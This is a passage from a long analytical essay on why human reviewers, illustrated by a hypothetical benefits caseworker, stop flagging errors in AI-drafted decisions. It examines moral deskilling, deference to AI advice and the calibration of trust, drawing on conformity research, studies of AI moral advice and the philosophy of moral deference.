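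### Practical wisdom in ordinary jobs

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extended the worry to everyday decisions such as hiring and lending. Yang (2026) sets out their argument to reply to it in *Against Moral Deference*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal. Eisikovits and Feldman's central concept is *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations.

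Eisikovits and Feldman argue that human beings flourish by using reason well, and that practical wisdom is a crucial part of this. People develop and keep practical wisdom by exercising it, so AI threatens it by gradually taking over decisions in which they do so. The two argue that this loss would be a worry even if AI were not biased and its decisions became fairer than human ones.

Only the argument's claim that judgment needs exercise bears on whether a caseworker can see errors, and someone can accept that claim while doubting that human flourishing consists in using reason. The argument also imagines a fair AI. If the system's drafts were fairer than the caseworker's own decisions, claimants would lose little when she stopped objecting, and the harm would fall mainly on her. Claimants would be harmed too if the system still made serious errors that she could once have caught.

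### Whether an AI adviser could train judgment

Eisikovits and Feldman assume that people will leave decisions to AI often enough to fall out of practice, but Yang considers this assumption weak. Yang discusses future "artificial moral agents", which would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without human intervention, and argues that even these systems could not bear responsibility. Without feelings such as pity and shame, they could not grasp why an outcome matters morally, and punishing one would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and hurt someone. People would therefore remain answerable for the decisions and have a strong reason to keep thinking about them.

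Yang also calculates that a system that is right 95 percent of the time on a single moral judgment would get a chain of five judgments entirely right only about 77 percent of the time, and a chain of ten just under 60 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects one along the way. The calculation gives people a reason to stay involved, but it does not show that they will or that they would catch the errors.

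Yang thinks an AI adviser could improve people's judgment if they stay involved. The proposal builds on Tsai and Ku, who find Eisikovits and Feldman's worry convincing and recommend that people heed an AI's opinion without deferring to it, which means considering it carefully but still deciding for themselves. Yang imagines a hospital committee that allocates organs. The AI compiles medical data, flags inconsistencies in patients' records and calculates the chances of survival, so the committee has more time to consider how to weigh length of life against its quality. When the AI and the committee disagree, the members have to examine its reasoning. They learn from this if the AI was right and practise criticising it if it was wrong.

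The benefits office shows that this depends heavily on how the work is arranged. The caseworker is formally responsible for every draft she approves, but that gives her little reason to think hard if nobody rechecks them. Yang considers the related worry that people will take the easy option even when they know better, like someone who comes home tired and stays in an armchair instead of going for a refreshing walk. Yang replies that moral decisions often have higher stakes. The stakes are high for the man in hospital, but the caseworker may lose nothing by taking the easy option.

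She also needs a view of her own to learn from a disagreement, and she may never form one if she reads the draft first. Handing over work that looks routine is also a problem, because people often notice what matters while doing it. The caseworker found the hospital letter by reading the file, and might have missed it if the AI had compiled the claimant's records and checked the dates, which are obvious jobs to give it.

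The people who fear moral deskilling still see uses for AI advice. Vallor suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or give them feedback on their decisions. Green thinks it could draw attention to ethical issues people might otherwise miss. They worry more about whether organisations will use it in these ways. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) raises the possibility that present technical, political and economic conditions will break the historical pattern in which automation eventually led to new and richer kinds of work.

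Yang accepts that practising basic tasks has value, and would not let children who are still learning to deliberate rely heavily on artificial moral agents. Yang thinks adults can always go back to doing the basic work themselves when they feel their skills need sharpening. This reply does not cover the newcomer in the benefits office, who is an adult but has never learned to judge a claimant's file. Yang also assumes that the experienced caseworker would notice her skills declining.

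### Why the loss may go unnoticed

Green's main comparison is with pilots. Green writes that autopilots could in principle handle a whole flight, but airlines and pilots reserve them for the uneventful parts so that pilots keep up the skills they need for take-off and landing. Everyone can recognise a bad landing, but a caseworker who approves an unfair draft usually hears nothing more about it. The claimant may not know that he can appeal, or may be too ill to try. If he appeals and wins, the decision may cite a rule about medical evidence, so she learns that she overlooked a rule but not that she treated someone unfairly.

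She cannot easily check herself either, because finding the unfair drafts among those she has approved would take the same ability that may have faded. An office could go on like this for years with everyone sincerely satisfied with the work. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on combining human and artificial intelligence, makes a similar point about work in general in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM). He expects deskilling from AI to become visible only in hindsight.

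The lack of feedback is also a problem for Vallor's argument, in which people learn from practice combined with correction. If the caseworker rarely found out which of her decisions were unfair, even before the AI arrived, her years of practice may have taught her less than Vallor assumes. She might have gained confidence without much skill, and so would have less skill to lose by using the AI.

A defender of the argument could answer that the caseworker learned from colleagues rather than from outcomes. A supervisor may have sent back a decision that was too harsh, or two caseworkers may have argued about a hard case. Vallor says that correction should come from people who already have the expertise. If so, AI would do the most damage where it ended these conversations, because colleagues have less to discuss when they are given a finished draft. An office could then lose moral skill even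 if each person still handled as many files as before.

### What endoscopists lost

The best-known measurement of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine and does not concern moral judgment. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. According to *Communications of the ACM*, their unaided detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

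This is what we would expect from deskilling, but a detection rate, like the caseworker's count of flags, also depends on how many cases there are to find. Suppose that 35.5 percent of patients had such growths and the doctors found them in 80 percent of those patients, giving a detection rate of 28.4 percent. The rate would fall to 22.4 percent if the doctors now found growths in only 63 percent of affected patients, or if they still found them in 80 percent but only 28 percent of the new patients had growths.

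The doctors' search habits may also have changed while their ability to recognise a growth stayed the same. A doctor used to software marking suspicious spots may scan the picture less thoroughly without the marks. The result for the patient is the same either way, but a hospital that wants to restore the old rate needs to know whether doctors must relearn what a growth looks like or get back into the habit of searching for it.

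The comparison between endoscopy and moral judgment is closest when the caseworker has to spot a detail, such as a date in a long file. It is weaker for her sense of fairness because, as Hovd's objection implies, she meets questions of fairness outside work too, whereas an endoscopist looks for growths only at work. Moral perception also draws on feeling. Yang, following Aristotle, argues that people recognise another person's suffering as morally important partly because it can pain them. An ability that rests on pity and shame may well survive a year without casework better than a trained skill in spotting details does.

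Moral perception, unlike a trained eye, might also weaken when someone loses contact with the people their decisions affect. If the caseworker used to read claimants' own words and now reads a summary, she may feel less for them even though she could still define unfairness. In that case, renewed contact with claimants would help her more than practice at deciding cases. The endoscopy figures cannot show whether moral perception is more or less easily lost than the ability to spot a growth.

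### The evidence on moral skill

Vallor, Green, and Eisikovits and Feldman base their case on an account of how people acquire moral skill, not on measurements of people whose moral judgment got worse. Research on how AI affects thinking in general is also at an early stage. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Of the 584 empirical papers, only 21 were specifically about AI. The 21 focused on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, almost always in university students and other adults, and relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

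The review cannot show how common or how large the harm is, because Žnidarič and colleagues deliberately looked for papers on negative effects and did not grade their quality. They present the idea that AI erodes higher-order thinking as a hypothesis suggested by early findings. They also cite broad reviews of older technologies, which found that the overall effect of digital media on cognitive performance is often trivial. People can therefore fear a new technology much more than the evidence justifies, although AI takes over more of a person's reasoning than a smartphone does.

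Some findings that people cite as evidence of deskilling don't measure a loss of skill. Communications of the ACM reports that law students who used chatbots were more prone to critical errors. That finding is about their work with the tool, and evidence of deskilling would have to show that they did worse without it than before they started using it. The same article describes a survey in which office workers said that generative AI made their tasks seem easier, but a task can seem easier without the person getting worse at it.

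Self-reports are especially weak evidence here. Asch's students greatly underestimated how often they had followed the majority, even just after the session. A caseworker who no longer notices unfairness cannot report how much of it she misses. To show that people have lost moral skill, researchers would have to test how they judge cases without the AI's answers, both before they start using the system and after long use. Staff at a similar office without the system would have to take the same tests, to separate the effect of the AI from that of a heavier workload or a change in the rules.

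Such a test is feasible because the dental ethics course that supplied the data on Rest's components already scored students' ethical sensitivity separately from their moral judgment. A version for benefits offices could give caseworkers complete files and ask what, if anything, concerns them, without saying that anything is wrong. Some files should be unfair in ways that are easy to overlook. Others should be entirely sound, so that a caseworker who has learned to suspect every file doesn't appear perceptive.

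## The view that people see the errors and defer

On this view, the caseworker still sees that the draft is unfair but defers, in belief or in action. This could explain a steep fall in flags, because a person can stop objecting within weeks, whereas a skill that took years to build would have to fade very quickly. Researchers have observed people deferring in this way on simple tasks with clear answers. It is harder to show that they do it with moral errors, because experiments on moral advice rarely include advice that everyone would call wrong.

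### How people learn to defer

People can learn to defer simply because a system is usually right. In the invented figures for last year, the caseworker sent back 157 drafts, of which 117 were sound. If someone had told her the result each time, she would have heard that she was wrong about three times as often as she was right, even though her threshold was the best one. She would also have learned to defer from her approvals. Ten of the 843 drafts she approved were unfair, but if no claimant appealed, all 843 would have looked like successes for the system.

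Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, who teach management science at ESMT Berlin, built a mathematical model of this kind of learning. In the model, according to the German science news service idw, a person supervises a machine that advises on decisions such as whether to perform a biopsy. She trusts the machine more after following a recommendation that proves correct. Caseworkers rarely get feedback as clear as a biopsy result.

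Objecting can also cost people money. De Véricourt, Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, and a colleague found that managers paid lower bonuses to workers who departed from an AI's recommendations. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers did this even when the departure was justified and led to a better result. The release presents this as a sign that many organisations rely too much on AI. But as TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* notes, the finding comes from a controlled experiment. It shows how managers can react, but doesn't measure how many employers behave this way.

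Penalties for going against advice can keep someone from objecting without changing her mind. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people for whom a mistake is worse if they made it against a recommendation. For example, a doctor may order a test the algorithm recommends because she fears missing a diagnosis after ignoring its advice. In the model, this extra loss makes people follow recommendations more often, whatever they believe about the case.

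The formula for the best threshold shows how large the loss would have to be in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworker still considers a missed error 14 times as bad as a false flag without a reprimand, but her supervisor now reprimands her for each false flag. If the reprimand is eight times as bad for her as the false flag alone, her best threshold rises from about 1.15 to 2.25, and she flags only 32 drafts, like the deferring caseworker. If the supervisor reprimands her for every flag, including correct ones, a reprimand about five times as bad as a false flag alone is enough to have the same effect. The managers in the bonus experiment similarly punished justified departures as well as unjustified ones.

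Sometimes the amount of work involved is enough to deter people from overriding an AI. Daniel Garcia, Juha Tolvanen and Alexander Wagner studied hotel managers who set room prices with the help of an algorithm. They found that managers struggled to adjust prices because there were so many recommendations, according to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from PLUS, Wagner's university in Salzburg. A manager who leaves a recommended price alone doesn't necessarily agree with it. Hotel prices are not a moral matter, but the same may be true of a caseworker with a long queue.

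People may also object less because they feel they share responsibility with the machine. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which suggests that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily when they delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person. But observers may not accept that shift. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judging people who had followed selfish advice shifted slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one. The average scores were 35.7 and 37.8, a very small difference given a standard deviation of about 25. A caseworker who expects the system to take the blame could be mistaken, but that expectation might still keep her from objecting.

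It might also keep her from reading the file. *Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and take in more information. If so, some people who stay silent because responsibility is shared never saw the error, and it would be wrong to count them as deferring.

Finally, the system carries the employer's authority. The agency bought it, put its draft ahead of the caseworker's judgment, and may record how often she departs from it. Sending a draft back may feel to her like contradicting her manager, even if no manager has seen it.

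### Informational and normative influence

Most of these pressures fit Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence. A long run of correct drafts is evidence, so its influence is informational and leads to deference in belief. A lost bonus or a manager's expectations exert normative influence, which leads to deference in action. Shared responsibility fits neither category well, because it weakens her reason to object without giving her information about the draft or about what others expect of her.

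Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction on 101 psychology students with a version of Asch's line task. Each student did the task twice, and the majority was wrong on 24 rounds in all. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed a button to answer, which was meant to keep their answers anonymous, made an average of 5.92. Informational influence may account for much of the remaining error, but some normative pressure probably remained too, because questionnaires showed that many students had not realised they were anonymous.

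A feeling of obligation had a much larger effect. In another condition, students were just as anonymous, but the researchers promised theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors. These students made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as the anonymous students without a group prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned an obligation to the other members, even though each wrong answer made the prize less likely. An office that sets its reviewers a joint accuracy target could end up with fewer objections and more errors.

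Students went along with other people's wrong answers much less often if they had written down their own answer first. Face to face, they averaged 1.67 errors, compared with 7.08 for students who had not written one down, even though they did not sign the sheet and knew that nobody would collect it. The caseworker reads the draft before forming an answer, and so has no earlier judgment to defend.

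The two influences can also strengthen each other. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who were unsure of their judgment to be more open to both. A caseworker who keeps hearing that her flags were wrong may lose confidence in her own view and also grow more anxious about disapproval. She may then defer partly because she believes the AI and partly to avoid disapproval. This research had people judge lines among human peers, so it applies to moral disagreements with software only by analogy.

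### Workers who could do the task without the AI

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that people follow an AI even when they would do better alone. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers (people paid to do small tasks online) classified simple images with recommendations from an AI, some of them plainly wrong. A substantial share of the workers followed the wrong recommendations, although people could do the task perfectly without help. The task was not moral, and each image had an obvious correct answer.

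An earlier conference paper, Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), reports three studies in which 1,085 workers followed an AI's wrong recommendations on between 8.8 and 26.5 percent of the tasks. They were less likely to follow identical recommendations from humans. Even the highest rate is below the 36.8 percent in Asch's experiment, and workers still resisted the AI's error on nearly three-quarters of the tasks. But a benefits agency would be unlikely to accept reviewers letting through a quarter of the errors they could easily have recognised.

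Liel and Zalmanson argue that earlier explanations, such as confidence in the AI or a wish to save effort, are incomplete. They propose that people also feel normative pressure, because an algorithm has legitimacy in the organisation that uses it. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and found that it partially mediated overreliance, meaning that it statistically accounted for some of the tendency to follow wrong advice. A worker could feel this discomfort because she feared the AI's power over her pay, which would be deference in action, or because its answer made her doubt what she saw, which is closer to deference in belief.

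Zalmanson (2024) gave belief a larger role in a talk about the research, *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow*. In the main experiment, workers followed the AI because they thought it was more capable than they were. They followed it more if they also thought it had formal authority, such as control over rewards or penalties. So the studies are good evidence that people with intact ability fail to object, but much weaker evidence that those people privately still believed the right answer.

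The balance between formal authority and perceived competence changed with the task. When workers had to recognise emotions in faces, which they considered less suitable for AI, they still followed wrong advice, but only formal authority explained this. This task may be a better guide to moral errors than the other image tasks, because many people doubt that software understands fairness. If they nonetheless approve the software's unfair drafts, the employer's authority is a more likely reason than admiration for the software's judgment.

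People may also follow AI less on moral questions than on images. Hedrih (2023) reports in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* that participants in another experiment conformed more to an AI when counting things and more to a human when interpreting an image. Calling a draft unfair usually involves both checking facts and interpreting them. Anyone can check the date on the hospital letter, but deciding whether it makes the draft unfair requires judgment.

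Liel and Zalmanson also found that workers followed the AI's errors less when they thought their decisions strongly affected real life. A loss of ability does not easily explain this, since high stakes cannot restore a lost skill. But the finding does not show what the workers did differently. They may have accepted the discomfort of disagreeing, or looked at the pictures more carefully. The caseworker's decisions have real consequences, but after a year of unanswered corrections, she may no longer feel that her check matters much.

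### Advice on trolleys

Researchers have mostly used dilemmas to test whether AI advice affects moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an experiment in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger onto the track.

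ChatGPT had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person and sometimes against it, so Krügel and colleagues could give participants opposite advice from the same chatbot. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States but analysed only the 767, or 41 percent, who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Advice changed judgments in both the bridge and switch dilemmas, and reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the advice made almost no difference. The effect of ChatGPT's advice is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 5.37 for the bridge and 3.76 for the switch), but these statistics do not measure how far opinion moved.

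The exclusions may have made the advice look more influential than it was. Krügel and colleagues had planned them in advance because they reasonably wanted to study people who understood what they had read. But people who paid no attention to the advice were probably more likely to forget it, and so to be excluded from the analysis.

The participants also said how they would have judged without the advice, and 80 percent gave the same answer as before. Yet these answers still differed according to which advice people had read. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people adopted the chatbot's random position as their own and underestimated its influence. If so, most of them did not defer in action, because people who do that know they disagree. The other 20 percent said they would have judged differently, but some of them may have found the argument convincing rather than deferring to it.

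The experiment could not show how people would have judged without advice, because everyone in it received some. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison group. In Japan, 111 people judged both trolley cases without advice. Another 1,814 then each considered one of four tasks, two of them trolley cases, with advice written by GPT-4. Ikeda attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an expert.

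Without advice, 50.5 percent approved of diverting the trolley (the switch case) and 22.5 percent of pushing the stranger (the bridge case). Advice had a modest effect in the switch case, with a Cramér's V of 0.264 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In the bridge case V was 0.092, which chance could easily explain. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little to change a judgment that rests on a strong negative feeling. If that is right, people would be least likely to defer on the moral errors that shock them most. But the earlier American experiment found the opposite for the bridge case, and Ikeda's comparison group answered all four tasks while the others answered only one, so the idea needs more evidence.

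Ikeda also found that, among the 906 people with AI advice, fear of making wrong decisions predicted a changed answer, but trust in AI did not. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of that fear raised the odds of a change by about 35 percent. The effect is small compared with everything else that made people differ, and a change was measured against the answer people said they would have given without advice. Still, the result suggests that some people defer because they distrust themselves, and that warning them about the AI's flaws might do little to help.

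### Cadets and their advisers

The best of the moral experiments recorded each person's own judgment before giving advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets over three months of simulated command exercises. A humanoid robot adviser helped 41 of them with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets, and a human adviser helped the other 21.

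At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. The cadets chose once without advice, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the median moved one step towards sacrificing civilians, a large effect by the usual conventions (r = 0.58). The robot and the human had almost the same influence. 20 of 41 cadets changed their answer after the robot's recommendation and 10 of 21 after the human's, though a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

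When the advice was reversed, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again, as did six who had not changed before. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians, and the effect was slightly larger than before (r = 0.65). Sixteen of the 30 returned to the option they had first chosen. They may have kept their own view all along and deferred to the adviser until the advice changed, but returning to their first choice does not prove it.

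The cadets' explanations give this reading only limited support. One wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death" (SIEMA was the adviser's name), but openly deferential remarks like this never made up more than 8 percent of the answers. Most cadets who changed their answers gave a moral reason, such as the lower number of deaths. Some who distrusted the robot said so bluntly, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice mostly changed how cadets weighed moral considerations and did not produce unthinking obedience. Like Asch's students, though, the cadets may have been reluctant to admit that they gave way.

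The order of the advice is another problem, because every cadet heard the case for fewer deaths first and the case for civilians second. No group answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answer because being asked the same question again suggested that the researcher wanted a different one. The cadets had worked with their advisers for three months, but Tossell and colleagues did not measure the advisers' moral influence at the start, so the study cannot show that any deference was learned.

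### Moral verdicts in ordinary conversations

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes ask an AI for moral judgments without any employer telling them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations instead of reading them. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95 percent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so this leaves room for error.

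They looked for conversations in which users handed their value judgments to the AI. In the most severe cases a user did this systematically, for example by telling the AI that she trusted only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were this severe, or between 150 and 1,500 in the sample. Even at that rate, the problem would affect many people because a popular assistant has so many conversations.

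In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, often about a partner, a relative or their own conduct, and they seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user visibly ended up with a value judgment that was not her own, but their method could detect this only if she expressed regret in the same conversation. They also did not check whether the verdicts were wrong, so the rarity of pushback cannot show that users overlooked or tolerated moral errors.

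The researchers did find signs that some users had acted against their own sense of what was right for them, in about 0.018 percent of conversations. These users typically sent a former partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then regretted it. According to the researchers' summary, users said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". They resemble the caseworker who doubts a draft and lets it through. But regret can make people remember doubts they did not have at the time, and an inauthentic message to a former partner is not necessarily morally wrong.

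### When following advice is not a failure

A participant who reads an argument for diverting the trolley and then approves of it may have acted reasonably. This is true even though Krügel and colleagues randomized which side the chatbot argued, because each participant saw only one piece of advice and could not know that the chatbot had also argued the reverse. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice on moral questions was as influential as human social pressure only when it included reasoning, as one would expect if people were responding at least partly to arguments.

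People can also sensibly follow advice they don't fully understand, as patients do with doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept this and treat deference as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. Evidence that the caseworker followed the system is therefore not enough to show that anything went wrong.

A defender of the view could answer that persuasion and deference lead to different behaviour later. If a reason has persuaded the caseworker, she should apply it to a similar file that comes without a draft. If she defers in belief, she relies on the system's reputation, so she should return to her own view once she learns that the system often gets such cases wrong. If she defers in action, she should object as soon as it is safe. None of the experiments on moral advice tested this by following people into new cases.

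To show that people see moral errors and defer, a study would need an AI output that is wrong by a standard the participants accept. It would also have to show that each participant could recognise such an error without the AI, noticed the one in this output, and let it stand. To show that the deference was learned, it would have to measure deference before and after participants found out that the AI was usually right or that objecting had negative consequences for them.

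| Research | Moral task | Clear error | Evidence of unaided judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liel and Zalmanson | No | Yes | Perfect performance without the AI |
| Krügel and colleagues | Yes | No | Only what people said they would have thought |
| Ikeda | Yes, in the trolley cases | No | A separate group without advice |
| Tossell and colleagues | Yes | Depends on the standard | Each cadet's first choice |
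| Sharma and colleagues | Often | Not assessed | None |

None of these studies combines a moral task, a clear error and proof that people could recognise it beforehand, though the one with cadets comes closest. Many of the cadets invoked the rule that soldiers should bear the risks of war to protect civilians, and by that rule, advice that favoured sacrificing every civilian was wrong. One cadet moved towards the advice but stopped at what he or she called the next best option, because choosing to kill only civilians "would make me a monster". This cadet seems to have seen a moral error and partly given way to it, but could equally have come to think that a million fewer deaths justified some of the sacrifice.

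## The view that the trust is warranted

A good reviewer should flag less when there is less to flag, so the drop in flags may not be a sign that something has gone wrong, though the explanations based on lost competence and deference both treat it as one. In the invented figures, the caseworker's best threshold after the developer's repair meant missing five of the ten remaining unfair drafts. A supervisor who found those five might still call her complacent, but whether that is fair depends on how much checking would have been enough.

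### Complacent compared with what?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised this question about people who monitor automated systems. Earlier researchers had inferred complacency mainly from the failures operators missed. Moray and Inagaki objected that even someone who checks as often as she should will miss some failures, because she cannot look everywhere at once. Complacency means checking too seldom, so to establish it researchers must work out how often an ideal observer would check in the same job. Moray and Inagaki add, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

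Moray (2003) called an operator complacent if she checks a system less often than the ideal observer would, sceptical if she checks it more often, and "eutectic" if she checks it about as often. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues likewise define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring, and treat a person's general tendency towards it as similar to trust but distinct from it. Someone can trust a system a great deal and still check it as often as necessary.

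The five drafts the caseworker missed do not prove that she is complacent, and the low number of unfair drafts does not prove that her trust is calibrated. Under Moray's criterion, both conclusions require the same benchmark.

### An ideal observer for a flight simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out such a benchmark for a flight simulation task with no moral content. They applied it to their replication of a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, who had concluded that people become complacent when automation is consistently reliable.

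The 24 participants had three equally important tasks. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, kept the fuel in two tanks at the right level, and watched four engine gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. Automation corrected 14 of them for one group and nine for another, and it alternated between these levels for two more groups. Participants had to catch the rest within ten seconds, and nobody told them when they had missed one. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

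The group with the reliable automation caught the smallest share of the uncorrected faults and looked at the gauges least. Earlier researchers would have called these people complacent, but Bagheri and Jamieson first asked how often they should have looked. They assumed that a person can look at one task per second, and gave each task a cost that falls from 1 if she never looks at it to 0 if she looks at it all the time. To find out how fast each cost falls, they ran pilot tests in which people looked at one task at a rhythm set by a metronome. The ideal observer then minimises

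C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

and x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel. The solution is to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It is almost identical for the two levels of reliability.

Compared with this ideal, the group with reliable automation looked at the gauges too rarely, and its monitoring got worse over the first three blocks. It then improved, and by the eighth of the twelve blocks these participants were monitoring about as efficiently as the others and moving towards the ideal. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency explained their results poorly, because it should have grown the longer participants worked with good automation.

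This supports the caseworker less than it seems to. Over the whole experiment, the group still monitored significantly worse than the ideal observer, and it kept catching fewer faults than the other groups even after its monitoring improved. The improvement over time, measured across all groups, could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Most of the other participants also monitored worse than the ideal observer.

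Oddly, the model measures the share of faults missed rather than the number, so missing two out of two counts as much as missing seven out of seven. That is largely why the ideal observer looks equally often at good and bad automation. If each missed fault carried the same penalty, she would look less often at automation that seldom failed. In a benefits office, it seems natural to count the unfair drafts missed, because each one harms a claimant. The best threshold then rises as errors become rarer. But an agency that had promised to catch, say, four-fifths of all unfair drafts would have to keep its reviewers as alert as before. Defining an ideal reviewer therefore requires choosing between these aims.

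There is little reason to expect people to find the ideal level of reliance on their own. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, participants made judgments with a decision aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two more reliable aids improved participants' sensitivity more than the least reliable one did, but participants came closer to the best result achievable with each aid when the aid was less reliable. This task did not involve moral judgments either.

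### The case for deferring to a better moral judge

Moray's criterion concerns how often to check a system, not whether the caseworker should ever accept its moral verdict in place of her own. Philosophers discuss that second question under the name of moral deference. They usually set aside cases in which the adviser knows more facts. Hardly anyone would find it strange, for example, if the caseworker accepted that some rule covers hospital stays because the system has the rulebook. In pure moral deference, she has all the relevant facts and still takes someone else's word that stopping the man's payments is fair.

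Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that even pure deference to a moral expert can be admirable and is sometimes obligatory. His reason is that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. They run a greater risk if they act on their own view when somebody else judges the moral question more reliably. On this argument, a caseworker who insisted on her own verdict against a better judge would be taking risks with claimants' lives in order to make up her own mind.

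Applying the argument correctly means considering how bad each kind of error is, as well as whether the caseworker or the system is more often right. The system was right about 117 of the 157 drafts that the caseworker flagged last year. Had she deferred on all of them, she would have avoided 117 false flags but let through 40 unfair drafts. Each unfair draft is 14 times as bad as a false flag, so together they would have done as much harm as 560 false flags. At that ratio, if she could not tell her stronger objections from her weaker ones, she should give them up only if the system was right in more than 14 out of 15 such disagreements. Enoch's argument allows for this because it requires other things to be equal, and taking away a sick man's income is a much graver wrong than making someone wait for a correct award.

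The argument also changes when many people consult the same adviser. Suppose eleven caseworkers vote on a hard question of fairness. Each is right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. A caseworker deciding alone would do better by following the system. But if all eleven follow it, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent if they each use their own judgment (an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem). In the benefits office, one person reviews each draft and there is no vote. But if a claimant appeals, the officials who hear the appeal add little protection when they rely on the system that wrote the draft.

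### What the critics object to

Enoch himself calls moral deference "fishy". Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* lists other people's words for it, including Alison Hills's "unacceptable" and Sarah McGrath's "off-putting". They are uneasy for different reasons.

Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Even if her belief is true, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why eating meat is wrong. She could not explain the reasons to anyone or work out whether they also apply to fish. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks ordinary adults have strong reasons not to rely on moral testimony in this way, though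 she allows that there are probably exceptions.

McGrath (2011) treats the unease about moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists, who think moral facts do not depend on anyone's opinion. Davia and Palmira illustrate the puzzle in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* with two examples. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because Sarah, who knows geography, told him. John believes that eating meat is permissible because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him. Only John's deference seems suspicious, but if moral facts are as real as the location of Tartu, it is hard to see why the two cases should differ. One possible answer is that nobody can identify the moral experts. Luc can check Sarah's answer on a map, but John has nothing comparable to check Stephanie's against. A more radical answer is that moral experts do not exist, an objection that Sreenivasan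 considers both mistaken and confused.

Enoch traces the fishiness of moral deference to emotion. A decent person is troubled by what makes an act wrong, such as a man losing his income while he lies in hospital. Someone who believes the draft is wrong only because an authority said so can be troubled just by the fact that it is wrong, which is a thinner reaction. Enoch points out that people feel similarly uneasy about other opaque evidence in moral matters, even when no expert is involved.

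In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions. Howell holds that deferring may be less good than finding out for oneself, but is almost always the right choice for someone who could not find out without substantial sacrifice. Working it out alone can have real value, but too little to justify the risk of doing something impermissible.

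The complaints of Hills and Howell, and Enoch's diagnosis, concern the person who defers. Making an AI more accurate would not resolve them, but a claimant who gets a fair decision has little reason to care about them. McGrath's puzzle and the denial of moral expertise concern the answer that person receives, and they cast doubt on Enoch's premise that people can find a more reliable judge and know that they have found one.

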